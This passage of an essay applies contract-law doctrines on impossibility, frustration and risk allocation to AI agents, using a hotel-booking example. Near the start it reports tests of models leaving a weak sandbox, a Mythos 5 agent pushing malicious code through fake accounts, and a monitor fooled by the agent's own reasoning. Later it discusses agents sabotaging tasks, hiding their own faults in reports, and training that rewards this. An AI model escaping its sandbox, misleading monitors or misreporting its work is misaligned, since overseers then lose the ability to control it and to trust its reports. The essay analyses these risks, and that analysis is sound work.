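In November Anthropic published a broader test called Siren, with more than 1,700 scenarios in which a routine task tempts the model to leave a deliberately weak sandbox. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the newest models looked or went outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios but rarely misused what they found. A clear description of the sandbox and its rules reduced the rate to about 2% or less, so stating rules in advance again seems to work better than leaving a model to infer its limits. But Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models raised the possibility that they were in a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers do not know whether training or suspicion made them careful. AISI and Anthropic disagree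 on a similar question about the British incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the models. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate the four incidents, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by the end of November 2026. Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written. A longer study in November covered Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the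 incident investigation. For now, the main outside check is the AISI findings, which concern a different test.

These experiments are also narrow. Almost all test whether a model can tell a real system from a simulated one, or whether it respects a boundary. None tests an ordinary instruction that has gone out of date, such as an order to book a hotel that closed last week. An agent may find ordinary premises easier to check, because nobody has told it to expect a fake world, but it may also overlook them more easily, because nothing about a booking form prompts it to think about them.

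### Whether anyone else would notice

A supervisor might still catch the error when an agent explains away a failed premise, but this is less likely if the supervisor relies on the agent's own explanation. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its automated monitors, an AI model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

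The difference has a parallel in the Gulf Oil case, where the judge relied on the company's books rather than the company's account of its costs. A principal who wants to know whether an agent's premise still holds should probably look at the evidence before reading the agent's view of it. But the agent's reasoning is sometimes the only clue. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

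People who use AI agents may be poorly placed to notice problems too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in ways its user did not expect, such as exceeding the requested scope, taking consequential actions without approval, or claiming to have done something it did not do. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those describing such failures, which identified 4,367. They then asked 73 experienced users about the 23 types of failure in these posts.

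The users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, though the survey measured only their impressions, not whether they actually overlooked such failures. People who had experienced a particular failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible, so people seem to learn to notice a failure partly by experiencing it. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that the number of posts is a poor guide to how common these failures are. People post about experiences that annoyed them, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample.

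Still, the finding fits the hotel example well. A confirmation for a closed hotel would show the right name, dates and price, so nothing would look wrong until 40 guests arrived. A much smaller error, such as a misspelled guest name, would be visible in the confirmation.

### Signs that the hotel has closed

Suppose the AI agent has spent an hour arranging the conference booking. It has compared room types, drafted a message to the guests and filled in the reservation form. Along the way it has found that the hotel's phone line is dead, its website shows a notice about "an incident on the premises", and the latest guest review is two weeks old. The booking site still offers 40 rooms at €180.

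Each sign has an innocent explanation. Phone lines fail, the incident may have been a burst pipe in the lobby, and guests do not write reviews every day. An agent that considered the signs one at a time, each in light of a nearly finished booking, could dismiss them all, as Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence that it was on the real internet. Applying those experiments to a hotel booking is an inference, but they suggest some precautions.

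The agent could write down at the start what the booking assumes, such as that the hotel is open, and what evidence would count against those assumptions. That would make it harder for the agent to reinterpret the notice on the website later. The agent could also show the evidence to a separate copy of itself that knows nothing about the booking, and ask only whether the hotel seems to be open. The experiments show that such a copy can read evidence quite differently. But the copy would lack useful context, such as an earlier message from the company saying that the hotel had changed its phone number. If the two disagree, the agent should check further before deciding.

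The agent should make its final check immediately before paying. Three turns after Mythos 5 read a warning, the warning had lost more than half its effect, and a check that the hotel is open may likewise have less effect an hour later, after a long series of forms. The company can help by phrasing its instruction as a condition. "Book only if you have confirmed that the hotel is open" leaves the agent less room to explain away a closure than "The hotel is open in May".

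The more harm a mistake would do, the less doubt it should take to stop the agent. If the reservation is free to cancel, the agent can make it, say that the hotel may be closed, and keep trying to reach someone there. If the €21,600 is due at once and nonrefundable, a dead phone line and an unexplained notice are enough reason to hold the payment until the agent knows what the incident was.

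## Who should carry the risk of the unexpected

Even a careful agent will sometimes miss the signs that a hotel has closed, and somebody then has to bear the loss. Judges in contract cases face the same problem, because excusing a promisor moves the loss to the promisee. In the Suez case, Judge Wright ruled against the shipowner partly because it was better placed than the government to insure against war. Some scholars think courts should decide whether to grant an excuse based on considerations like this.

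### The superior risk bearer

Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, argued that the loss should fall on the party who can bear it more cheaply, the "superior risk bearer". The court should excuse the promisor if the promisee is the superior risk bearer; otherwise the promisor must perform or pay damages. The parties would probably have chosen this arrangement themselves, since handling the risk more cheaply leaves them more money to share.

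Prance (1986), in *Commercial Impracticability*, breaks the theory into four steps. A judge first asks which party could have avoided the loss at lower cost. If neither could have done so at reasonable cost, she compares them as insurers, asking which could better estimate the likelihood of the event, which could better estimate the size of the loss, and which could cover the loss more cheaply. A business can cover a loss by buying a policy, keeping reserves, or making so many similar deals that one failure hardly matters.

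Posner later gave the example of a grower who sells his crop in advance to a grain elevator (a firm that buys and stores grain) and then loses the crop to blight. Courts usually excuse the grower. He had every reason to prevent the blight, so it was probably unavoidable, and the elevator buys from many growers whose crops will not all fail in the same season.

Suppose blight destroys one crop in twenty, and the elevator loses $10,000 each time a crop fails to arrive. The average loss is $500 per contract, whoever carries it. The grower has only one crop, and a $10,000 bill might ruin him, so he would buy insurance. It costs him $800 because the insurer has to inspect farms, handle claims and make a profit. The elevator has contracts with 200 growers and expects about ten failures a year, so it can set aside $500 per contract and spend perhaps $50 more on managing the fund. Carrying the risk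 therefore costs the elevator $550 and the grower $800, so excusing the grower saves $250. If the elevator pays $650 less for the crop in return for carrying the risk, it gains $100 and the grower gains $150.

The elevator's advantage depends on blight striking the growers separately. If one blight ruins a whole region, the elevator loses nearly all its crops at once, and its size does not help much.

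Posner and Rosenfield also gave an example, which Prance reproduces, where the promisor should carry the loss. A large company that mines coal and sells furnaces promises its furnace customers coal at a price tied to general inflation. The price of coal then quadruples, and the company says keeping its promises would bankrupt it. Posner and Rosenfield would not excuse the company, because it could have held back enough coal, or bought enough in advance, to cover everything it had promised. The customers could have made backup purchases too, but would have wasted that money if the company had delivered.

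### Twenty years of coal

Posner (1986), by then a federal appeals judge, considered a coal contract in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* In 1978, an Indiana electric utility had agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from a mine in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton, and clauses allowing increases had raised it to $44 by 1985.

By then other utilities were selling electricity for less than it cost Northern Indiana to generate its own from that coal. The state regulator told Northern Indiana to buy the cheaper electricity wherever possible, and the utility could no longer expect to pass the cost of the coal on to its customers. In April 1985 Northern Indiana asked a court to release it from the contract. A jury instead awarded Carbon County $181 million, and the mine, which had no other customer, shut down. The appeals court upheld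 the award.

Posner's main reason was that a fixed price is meant to divide the risk of market changes between buyer and seller. A buyer who agrees to pay $40 a ton saves $10 a ton if the market price rises to $50 and overpays by $10 if it falls to $30. If a court released him whenever the market fell, he would keep the gains when it rose without bearing the losses. The judges in *Paradine v. Jane* had reasoned similarly about a tenant who keeps the profits of a good year. Northern Indiana had taken on more risk than most buyers by guaranteeing a minimum price and a fixed quantity, because it wanted an assured supply of low-sulphur coal.

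The regulator's orders did not excuse the utility, because they only stopped it from making its customers pay for its bad forecast. Posner thought an order to close a plant because of a safety hazard would have triggered the contract's force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party.

Prance, writing in the same year, objects to courts that treat a price clause as settling every risk of rising costs. Parties who expect prices to rise might still have agreed, if asked, that beyond some point the price would have to change. That is a good argument against treating any fixed price as conclusive, but it has less force against Posner's decision, since the utility had guaranteed both a price floor and a quantity.

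Carbon County also asked the court to order the utility to keep buying coal. Posner refused, and used invented figures to explain why. If the coal costs $20 a ton to mine, the contract price is $40, and the utility can buy coal elsewhere for $10, continuing would mean spending $20 to produce something available for $10. It would be better for the utility to stop buying and pay the mine's owners their lost profit of $20 a ton. In Posner's view, the utility was therefore right to stop, although it had to bear the loss. The miners and shopkeepers of Hanna, Wyoming, who lost their livelihoods when the mine closed, got nothing because they were not parties to the contract.

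### Whether judges can use the theory

Posner wrote in the coal case that the excuse doctrines exist "for shifting risk to the party better able to bear it", which summarizes the 1977 theory. But he did not have to decide whether the utility or the mine was the better insurer, because their contract had already allocated the risk. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, says that no judicial opinion has ever applied the theory's test, and Wirtz writes that the 1977 article "has not been influential".

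The factors for deciding who should carry a risk often conflict. A promisor usually knows more about what might go wrong in his business, while a promisee knows more about what a failed delivery would cost her. In one of Prance's cases, a contractor ordered a custom-built truck from a Chevrolet dealer, and General Motors cancelled the order. The dealer may have been better able to judge how likely that was, but the contractor knew what doing without the truck would cost. A Minnesota court held the dealer liable, but Prance sides with the dealer because the contractor insured itself cheaply by keeping its old truck running all season.

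Judges also lack the facts they would need to apply the test. Prance applies it to six reported cases to show that it works, but in three of them the opinions omit the facts needed to decide who could insure more cheaply, and he calls his answers in two others speculative. He argues that the lawyers had not offered the evidence because no court had asked for it, and that if courts used the test, the parties would bring the facts and a useful body of precedent would develop. That may be true of a dispute over $181 million, but in smaller cases comparing two companies' finances could cost more than the sum at stake.

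Posner's explanation of *Krell v. Henry* has a similar weakness. He thought the court was right to excuse Henry because Krell could let the rooms again, at a high price, for the new coronation date. The judges did not base their decision on that, and Krell's counsel had complained that Krell lost the chance to let the rooms to anyone else.

Businesses have not adopted the superior-risk-bearer theory either. *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law* (Bayern, 2019) reviews a study by Uri Benoliel of contracts between sophisticated firms. Most of the firms left the ordinary legal rule in place. None of those that changed it wrote in the superior-risk-bearer test, and few of their clauses seemed consistent with that test. The firms that kept the ordinary rule may have thought a clause about remote events was not worth drafting. But the theory is supposed to describe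 what such parties would want, and the study is evidence against that.

Other critics accept that the cheaper insurer should carry the risk but doubt that excuse is a good way to arrange it. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* (Wagner, 1995) reports their views before answering them. Alan Sykes called the defense crude and thought it increased uncertainty and litigation for very little economic benefit. An ordinary insurance policy has a stated limit, a known premium, and a payment that depends on the size of the loss, whereas an excuse covers all of the loss or none of it. If a court excuses sellers only for losses above $1 million, a seller who loses $990,000 bears all of it and a seller who loses $1,010,000 bears none, and neither could have known the threshold in advance.

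George Triantis, another of the critics Wagner discusses, argued that courts no longer need the doctrine to carry out the parties' presumed intentions about risk. Some critics go further and say that parties necessarily allocate even the risks they cannot identify. A seller who accepts the risk of higher fuel costs has accepted it whether the cause is a war, a strike or something nobody has thought of.

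Johnston draws on Victor Goldberg, who criticized Eisenberg's test of tacit assumptions because it neither explained nor justified the results of the classic cases. Johnston thinks the same is true of Posner and Rosenfield's test. He also worries that a party who expects a court to excuse him has less reason to take precautions. If courts rarely excuse anyone, a party who wants protection must ask for a clause and pay for it, and his request warns the other side of the risk.

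Wagner replies that the critics expect too much of real contracts, because markets are imperfect and even rational parties can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both. He argues that the defense gives both parties sound incentives. *Taylor v. Caldwell*, though not his example, illustrates this. If the concert promoters had been sure of recovering every pound after a fire, they would have had no reason to limit their early spending on advertising. The owners had plenty of reason to prevent a fire even if it excused them from performing, because they would still lose their hall and their fees.

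The critics are probably right that courts cannot make the full comparison reliably, since even Prance, who favors it, seldom could. The theory is more convincing as an account of which facts matter. It explains why the grower with the blighted crop deserves more sympathy than the coal company with a vast mine, even if it cannot settle cases that fall between those two.

### Who pays when an AI agent is wrong

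These writers were discussing contracts between businesses, so applying their ideas to AI agents is an inference. Because an AI agent has no money of its own, the loss from paying for a closed hotel stays with the principal unless the law or a contract moves it to the operator (the firm that runs the agent as a service), the developer (the firm that trained the underlying model), or a third party such as the hotel.

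The operator resembles the grain elevator. If one booking in a thousand went wrong in this way and cost €21,600, the average loss would be €21.60 per booking, which an operator with thousands of customers could add to its price. The operator or the developer may also be able to prevent the error by making the agent confirm that a hotel is open before paying. But the company knows what the rooms are worth to it and may hear first that the conference has moved. If the operator covered every loss, the company would have less reason to pass on the news. Insurers call this moral hazard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the type of policyholder and the type of risk among the factors that determine how effectively insurers reduce it.

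The factors conflict here too. A sensible division might have the operator bear losses caused by the agent ignoring information it had, and the company bear losses that depend on facts only the company knew. If the service contract already divides the losses, Posner's reasoning suggests that division should stand, although standard terms that a customer could not negotiate are weaker evidence of a real choice than the terms of a 20-year coal contract.

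The coal case also shows that who pays for a loss and whether to continue are separate decisions. Suppose the company books 40 nonrefundable rooms and then cancels the conference. It has lost the €21,600, but the agent should not order airport transfers for guests who are not coming.

Posner could disregard the people of Hanna because he was deciding only what the utility owed under its contract. An AI agent cannot disregard outsiders, because its own actions may harm them. The organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not agreed to carry any risk.

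### Noticing and deciding

Posner and Rosenfield distinguish between knowing how likely an event is and knowing how large a loss it would cause. In a contract dispute, one party often knows the first and the other knows the second, and a judge has to make one of them bear the loss. An AI agent and its principal are supposed to be on the same side, so they can combine what they know.

In the hotel example, the agent may be the first to see that the conference's website shows a new date, but the company knows whether its staff need to be in the city on the old date anyway, perhaps for meetings with a client. This suggests that the agent should have a duty to notice and report changes, and that the company should decide what to do about them.

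An agent can go wrong by treating the duty to notice a change and the power to act on it as the same thing. If it thinks noticing a change entitles it to respond, it might book 40 rooms for the new dates because of one web page. If it thinks it should ignore decisions it cannot make, it might book the old dates without mentioning the website. The agency rule on changed circumstances supports keeping the two separate, since it requires a legal agent to pay attention but never adds to his authority.

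### What a question costs

Suppose the agent finds a forum post saying that the conference has moved to another city. The organizers' website does not mention a move. The agent puts the chance that the post is right at 5 percent, and the hotel requires full, nonrefundable payment now.

If the agent books at once, the expected loss is 5 percent of €21,600, or €1,080. If it asks the company, a manager might spend twenty minutes on the message, which costs about €30 at €90 an hour. Asking is cheaper unless the chance of a move is below 30 divided by 21,600, which is about 0.14 percent, or one in 720.

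At 5 percent, the agent probably still has authority to book, because one forum post is not enough to conclude that the company no longer wants the rooms. The calculation gives it a reason to ask even when it does not need permission. But if the rooms cost more than the €25,000 budget, the agent has to go back to the company, however unlikely a loss may be.

The table changes some of the assumptions the result depends on. It also adds to the €30 any loss that could still occur while the agent waits or after it has asked.

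| Assumptions | Expected loss from booking at once | Expected cost of asking first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a move, no refund, prompt and correct answer | €1,080 | €30 | Ask |
| The manager can find out about the move only half the time | €1,080 | €570 | Ask |
| Cancelling costs 10% of the price | €108 | €30 | Ask |
| Cancelling costs 10%, and the chance of a move is 1% | €21.60 | €30 | Book |
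| 10% chance of losing the rooms while waiting, and replacements cost €3,400 more | €1,080 | €353 | Ask |
| The same risk of losing the rooms, and the chance of a move is 1% | €216 | €367 | Book |

The extra €3,400 is what would remain of the budget after the original booking, and it matters only if the conference has not moved. If no other rooms were available at any price, waiting would be much riskier. The agent could reduce that risk by asking the hotel to hold the rooms for a few hours.

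The estimate of 5 percent is the least reliable number, because it comes from the agent, and Mythos 5 lowered a similar estimate when Anthropic pressed it. In the simplest version of the hotel case, a lower estimate would not matter, since even at 1 percent the expected loss of €216 is much more than €30. But if waiting might lose the rooms, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a move is above about 1.7 percent. An agent that lowered its estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent without new evidence could then persuade itself not to ask.

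Comparing expected losses also treats a 5 percent chance of losing €21,600 as equivalent to a certain loss of €1,080. A small company that could not easily bear the larger loss should want its agent to ask sooner, just as the grower would pay $800 to get rid of a risk that costs $500 on average. The calculation also includes only the company's money. If a mistake would hurt someone else, the agent has to consider that harm too, which may have no sensible price.

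The cost of a message also varies. A booking rests on perhaps a hundred facts that could be false. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of being false, and any false one would waste the whole price, asking about all of them separately would cost €3,000 and prevent an expected loss of about €216. A manager who received a hundred questions would also soon stop reading them carefully. It therefore makes more sense for the agent to ask when it has found a specific sign of trouble, such as the forum post, and to include its other doubts in the same message.

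## Changed circumstances that the party itself brought about

An AI agent that reads that a conference has moved to another city did not cause the move. But sometimes the party who complains of changed circumstances caused them, and contract law then refuses to excuse him. The older definitions include this limit. Blackburn's condition in *Taylor v. Caldwell* applied only if the hall perished without the promisor's fault, and Lord Radcliffe's test of 1956 requires that neither party be in default. The American Restatement (Second) of Contracts similarly requires, in sections 261 and 265, that the event occur "without his fault". Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code does not mention fault, but Chajet quotes an official comment under which a seller loses his protection if he causes or colludes in the government order that stops him.

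These phrases leave much open. According to Wirtz, the Restatement does not settle what kinds of fault, other than acting on an unreasonable assumption, should defeat the defense. English judges have had to decide whether fault includes a business choice that nobody would call wrongful.

### Five trawlers and three licenses

The leading case is *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian appeal decided by the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from much of the British Empire. Maritime National Fish had hired a steam trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, from Ocean Trawlers. In July 1932 they renewed the hire for a year from October, at $590.97 a month, a quarter less than before. The ship could fish only with an otter trawl, a type of net that already required a license under Canadian law.

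Maritime operated four other trawlers with the same gear. In March 1933 it applied for licenses for all five, and the Acting Minister answered that it could have three and should say which ships they were for. Maritime named three of the other four. On 1 May, the day after it became illegal for Maritime to fish with the *St. Cuthbert*, it offered her back to her owners and claimed that the contract had ended through no act of its own. The owners sued for the hire.

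The trial judge accepted the defense and thought Maritime had no duty to lay up another boat instead. The Canadian appeal court reversed him because Maritime had renewed the hire knowing about the licensing law, without asking for a protective clause, and because it had chosen which ships got licenses. The Privy Council relied on the second reason. Maritime could have had a license for the *St. Cuthbert* by naming her, so "the act and election" of Maritime kept her in port. The judges treated its reasons for preferring the other three as irrelevant.

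The Privy Council borrowed the label "self-induced frustration" from Lord Sumner, who had used it in passing in a 1918 case about a ship requisitioned in wartime. The owners had told the Admiralty which of their ships they would rather give up. The Privy Council thought this preference probably made little difference, because the Admiralty would take whichever ship suited it. The Canadian Minister, by contrast, did what Maritime asked. A party therefore doesn't lose the defense just by expressing a preference if somebody else really makes the decision.

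### Two barges, one of which sank

Nothing in the *Maritime* judgment suggests that licensing the *St. Cuthbert* would have forced the company to break another contract. The carrier in the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V* (1990), usually called *The Super Servant Two*, did face that problem. Wijsmuller had agreed to carry a drilling rig, the *Dan King*, from Japan to the North Sea in the summer of 1981. The contract let it use either of two special barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It planned to use *Super Servant Two*, which sank in the Zaire River in January 1981 while unloading another rig. *Super Servant One* was already committed to other contracts for the period. About two weeks after the sinking, Wijsmuller told Lauritzen, the rig's owner, that it would use neither barge.

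The parties then agreed on a slower and more awkward method, a barge pulled by a tug, which cost both of them money. Each sued the other for its loss. In deciding whether the sinking had frustrated the contract, the court assumed that Wijsmuller's account of its schedule was true. It held that the contract was not frustrated, even if nobody had been careless.

The contract allowed Wijsmuller to carry the rig, the *Dan King*, on either barge, so the sinking of *Super Servant Two* did not make performance impossible. Wijsmuller made it impossible by deciding to keep *Super Servant One* on other work. It had a real choice, since it used *Super Servant One* for one of the cargoes it had meant for the lost barge, but not for the *Dan King*.

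There is also an argument from timing. Frustration ends a contract at once, without anyone having to decide anything. *Lauritzen A/A v Wijsmuller BV*, an online digest of the judgment, includes this among Lord Justice Bingham's five propositions. But on the day the barge sank, nobody could have said which of Wijsmuller's customers had lost their contracts. If that depended on what Wijsmuller decided in the following fortnight, the company could have chosen which customers to let down without owing them damages.

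Critics of the rule reply that such a supplier will be in breach whatever it does. If a carrier has two barges, with one customer for each, and loses one barge in a storm, it has to let down one customer, who can say that the carrier chose to. A carrier with one barge and one customer would be excused after the same storm. Phang (1992), in *Frustration in English Law*, looks to American law for a solution to cases where a party "would otherwise be bound to be in breach". Section 2-615(b) lets a seller of goods share what is left among his customers, but sharing doesn't work for a load that can't be divided, such as a drilling rig.

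The critics seem right about causation. Once the barge sank, some customer was certain to go without, so it is a little artificial to blame Wijsmuller's choice of which one. The court's result is easier to defend as an allocation of risk. Wijsmuller decided how much work to take on with two barges, and it benefited from keeping the option to use either. If the contract had named *Super Servant Two* alone, the case would have been much like the music hall fire.

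A supplier can also protect itself by contract, as Wijsmuller did in clause 17, which let it cancel after accidents at sea, among other events. The trial judge held that Wijsmuller could rely on this clause if the barge sank without negligence, and Lauritzen did not appeal on that point. The general law would not have excused Wijsmuller even in that case. McKendrick, in *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, uses the case to show the value of such clauses.

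### Carelessness, and a boiler that exploded

Lauritzen alleged that Wijsmuller's negligence had caused the sinking. Wijsmuller argued that negligence would not matter unless it had acted deliberately or broken a duty it owed to Lauritzen, and that it owed no such duty in January, months before the voyage. The court rejected this argument, and Bingham asked instead whether the party had "the means and opportunity to prevent" the event and still caused it or let it happen. Phang quotes this passage and thinks reasonable control should organize the whole doctrine.

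Negligence also defeated clause 17. Its words were wide enough to cover a careless sinking, but Bingham noted that most of the events it listed, such as wars and canal closures, were beyond Wijsmuller's control. The clause also lacked the words "howsoever caused", which appeared in another clause protecting Wijsmuller against claims for damage to the rig. Lauritzen could easily insure the rig against damage, but would have had more trouble insuring against a carrier that negligently lost its own barge and cancelled.

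How careless a party must be to lose the defense is less settled. In a House of Lords case from the Second World War, Lord Russell described a range of conduct, from a man who sinks his own ship to a singer who sits in a draft and loses her voice. He did not want to assume that everyone in that range would lose the defense.

That case, *Joseph Constantine Steamship Line Ltd v Imperial Smelting Corpn Ltd* (1942), is the authority on frustrating events whose cause is unknown. The steamship *Kingswood* had reached the anchorage off Port Pirie in Australia to load a cargo when her auxiliary boiler blew up. Both sides accepted that the delay was long enough to frustrate the voyage. The charterers claimed damages for the failure to load, and argued that the owners could rely on frustration only if they proved that the explosion was not their fault. An arbitrator had found the explosion to be "of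 an unprecedented character" (*Imperial Smelting Corporation, Ltd. v. Joseph Constantine Steamship Line, Ltd*, King's Bench Division, 1940). There was no evidence of what caused it.

The House of Lords decided for the owners. A party that relies on frustration must prove the event, but whoever alleges that the party brought it about must prove that. Viscount Simon gave the example of a ship in a convoy that an enemy torpedoes and that sinks with all hands. It would be absurd to make her owners prove that the dead crew had kept a good lookout. Under this rule, some careless owners will escape liability because the evidence is lost, but the opposite rule would make innocent owners pay damages whenever a disaster destroyed the evidence of their care.

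### Liable, but not bound to do the impossible

A party that loses the defense stays liable, which usually means that it must pay. Maritime had no use for the ship and did not have to fish illegally, but it still owed about $3,546 in hire for May to October 1933. If the promised act has become impossible, a party at fault must compensate the other side instead of performing. Wijsmuller was liable for damages, but no court would have ordered it to carry a rig on a barge that had sunk in the Zaire River.

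The law does not support the conclusion that a party with no excuse, because it caused the problem itself, must still perform somehow. An AI agent might draw that conclusion and try to deliver the 40 rooms anyway, using the company's money or leaving an outsider to bear the loss from its own mistake. Applying the law to AI agents is an inference made here, and the judges did not take that step.

Fault should instead affect what the agent reports and how much latitude it has. The principal needs to know that the agent caused the change. An agent facing an emergency might claim some room to depart from its instructions, as the shipmaster with the spoiling cargo could. An agent that caused the emergency has a weaker claim, partly because its judgment has just failed and partly because it may want to cover up the failure.

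### Four ways to lose a free hold

Suppose on Monday the hotel agrees to hold 40 rooms for the conference at €180, free of charge, until 6 p.m. on Friday. The company wants to check the guest list first, and on Wednesday it tells the AI agent to book. The agent does not book by the deadline. On Saturday the hotel still has the rooms, but they now cost €205. The total is now €24,600, €3,000 more than before but still within the €25,000 budget.

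The simplest explanation is that the agent was careless and perhaps noted the deadline as Saturday. If the hotel had raised its rate, the agent could have booked within the budget and reported the difference. But a budget with room for price rises does not suggest that the company was willing to pay for an agent's missed deadlines. Booking at once would also hide the mistake in a part of the budget where nobody would look for it. The agent should ask the hotel for another free hold, then tell the company that the first one expired because the agent failed to confirm it, that this adds €3,000 to the cost, and that it is waiting for a decision. If the hotel refuses a second hold, rooms are going quickly and nobody at the company answers, it is probably better to book than to leave 40 people without beds. The agent should then stay within the budget and begin its report by saying that the lapse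 was its own fault.

"The hotel has raised its rate" would be true, as it was true that the Minister had not licensed the *St. Cuthbert*. But both statements leave out the speaker's own part in what happened, which is what the other side most needs to know.

In the second version, the agent released the hold on purpose and without authority, for example because it had decided that a hotel nearer the station would suit the guests better. The company may reasonably not want this agent to continue with the booking, so the agent should report what it did and take no further steps. In particular, it should not book the hotel near the station.

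Suppose the agent had two urgent tasks on Friday afternoon, the hotel booking and a visa application for another manager, and finished only the visa application. Wijsmuller faced a similar problem in *Super Servant*, but its customers had competing interests and no common superior. Both of the agent's tasks came from one company, which could have ranked them, so the agent should have asked on Friday morning, when it could see both deadlines, which to do first. The visa may well have been the right choice, and the agent need not apologize in its report. But it should tell the manager who wanted the rooms that it put another task first, so that she can object to the ranking before it happens again.

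Finally, another agent in the same system may have caused the lapse, for example one that cancels the company's unused reservations. Bingham wrote that English law ordinarily "treats a party, his servants and agents as one", so the company would be responsible to the hotel for both agents. The booking agent did nothing wrong, but it should not describe the lost hold as an outside event. Otherwise a system could create its own excuses by dividing up the work, with one agent removing the hold and another truthfully reporting that it was gone. The booking agent should name the other agent in its report if it can find out which one it was, because that agent may otherwise cancel the next hold too.

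A company should not be treated as having caused a change just because another copy of the model its agent runs on caused it. If a different company's agent took the last hotel rooms, that is an outside event for this company even if both agents run on the same model, just as it would be if both companies used the same travel agency.

### An agent that wants to be rid of a task

If an agent may stop after causing the failure itself, it could make a task impossible in order to escape it. Something similar may have happened in the *Maritime* case. Maritime had given notice in January 1933 that it would neither renew the hire nor buy the ship, so it already had no long-term interest in her when the Minister asked it to choose. A court does not need to find out whether this affected the choice, because Maritime had to pay the hire either way and so could not get out of the contract by leaving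 the ship off its list.

An AI agent pays no damages, so something else has to deter it from bringing about the changed circumstances itself. Requiring it to continue would be a poor deterrent, because the task is already impossible and the requirement would burden an agent that had made an honest mistake just as much. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that accidentally cut off its own target was right to try to give up, whatever it did afterwards.

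A better answer lies in how developers and companies treat the result. An evaluator who excuses an unfinished booking after a fire should not excuse one the agent sabotaged. The company can also hand the task back or give it to another agent, so that the sabotage only delays it. Neither measure works unless somebody learns the cause, so reporting the cause matters more than stopping work.

Training could easily reward an agent for making its own task impossible. When Anthropic rewarded models for accepting failure, the tasks were impossible from the start, so a model had no reason to break them. If a developer extended the same reward to ordinary tasks and checked only whether the agent had honestly reported that it could not finish, an agent might learn that breaking a task is the quickest way to earn the reward. The developer would also have to check whether the agent had made the task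 impossible.

### Who should have to prove it when there are logs

The rule in *Joseph Constantine* suits cases like an exploded boiler, where neither side can find out much about what happened. Other branches of shipping law put the burden of proof on the party who had control. In the UK Supreme Court's *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA* (2018), a dispute about coffee damaged by condensation at sea, the carrier had to prove it had taken proper care, since the coffee was in its hands. McKersey (2019) reports in *The Perennial Question* that Lord Sumption also remarked in that case that the burden of proof is "very rarely" decisive, because a trial judge can usually find some evidence to go on.

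AI agents should make unexplained losses rarer still. A complete log of what the agent read and did would show when it placed the hold, what deadline the hotel gave, and whether it tried to confirm. But the operator usually has that log, and the company may never see it. If whoever alleges fault must prove it, a company that lost €3,000 would have to prove its case from the other side's records. The *Volcafe* approach looks fairer. The operator should produce the log, and if the log is missing for the relevant hours, the operator should have to show that its agent did not cause the loss. Unlike the owners of the *Kingswood*, who did not choose to be without an explanation, the operator chose what to record.

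Logs are much better at showing what an agent did than why it did it. The agent's reasons are in its own words, which biased reasoning can make misleading. The Privy Council's refusal to speculate about motive helps here, because the company needs only the sequence of events to decide whether the lapse was the agent's doing. Whether the agent forgot the hold or wanted to lose it matters mostly to whoever decides if the agent should be trusted with the next booking.

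Even a complete log records only the agent's side. It might show that the agent sent its confirmation at 5 p.m. on Friday and that the hotel had already given the rooms away. The agent should then attach to its report the hotel's message granting the hold until 6 p.m., because that message shows the confirmation was on time.

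## Why courts excuse so rarely, and how that guards against pretext

Even if a log shows that an AI agent did not cause the change it reports, the change may still be a poor reason to stop. Hotel rates and conference programs change all the time, so anyone who regrets a commitment can usually find some change to blame. Judges have protected promisees from such excuses mainly by rejecting nearly all of them.

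### One excuse in 195 cases

Rising costs alone seldom excuse a promisor. In the cases described earlier, judges refused relief for cost increases of 14% to 52.2%. Based on these older cases, an importer whose parts became 25% more expensive because of a new tariff would probably still have to deliver at the agreed price. A tariff is an act of government, which can matter, but it makes delivery more expensive without forbidding it.

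New York is especially strict, and its law matters outside the state. Johnston cites a study of almost 3,000 contracts from company filings in 2002, in which about half of the non-merger contracts that named a governing law specified New York law. The leading New York case is *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987). Kel Kim had leased an empty supermarket for a roller-skating rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. During an insurance crisis in the mid-1980s, it could not get a policy for more than $500,000. New York's highest court refused to excuse it. Under the court's test, an event excuses performance only if it destroys the subject matter of the contract or the means of performing it, and only if the parties could not have foreseen the event or guarded against it in the contract.

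Johnston found 195 New York cases that cite or discuss *Kel Kim*, and the court granted an excuse in only one. Performance in that case would have violated a court order that barred contact between the parties to a family dispute. He found no New York decision since 1987 that excused anyone for frustration of purpose.

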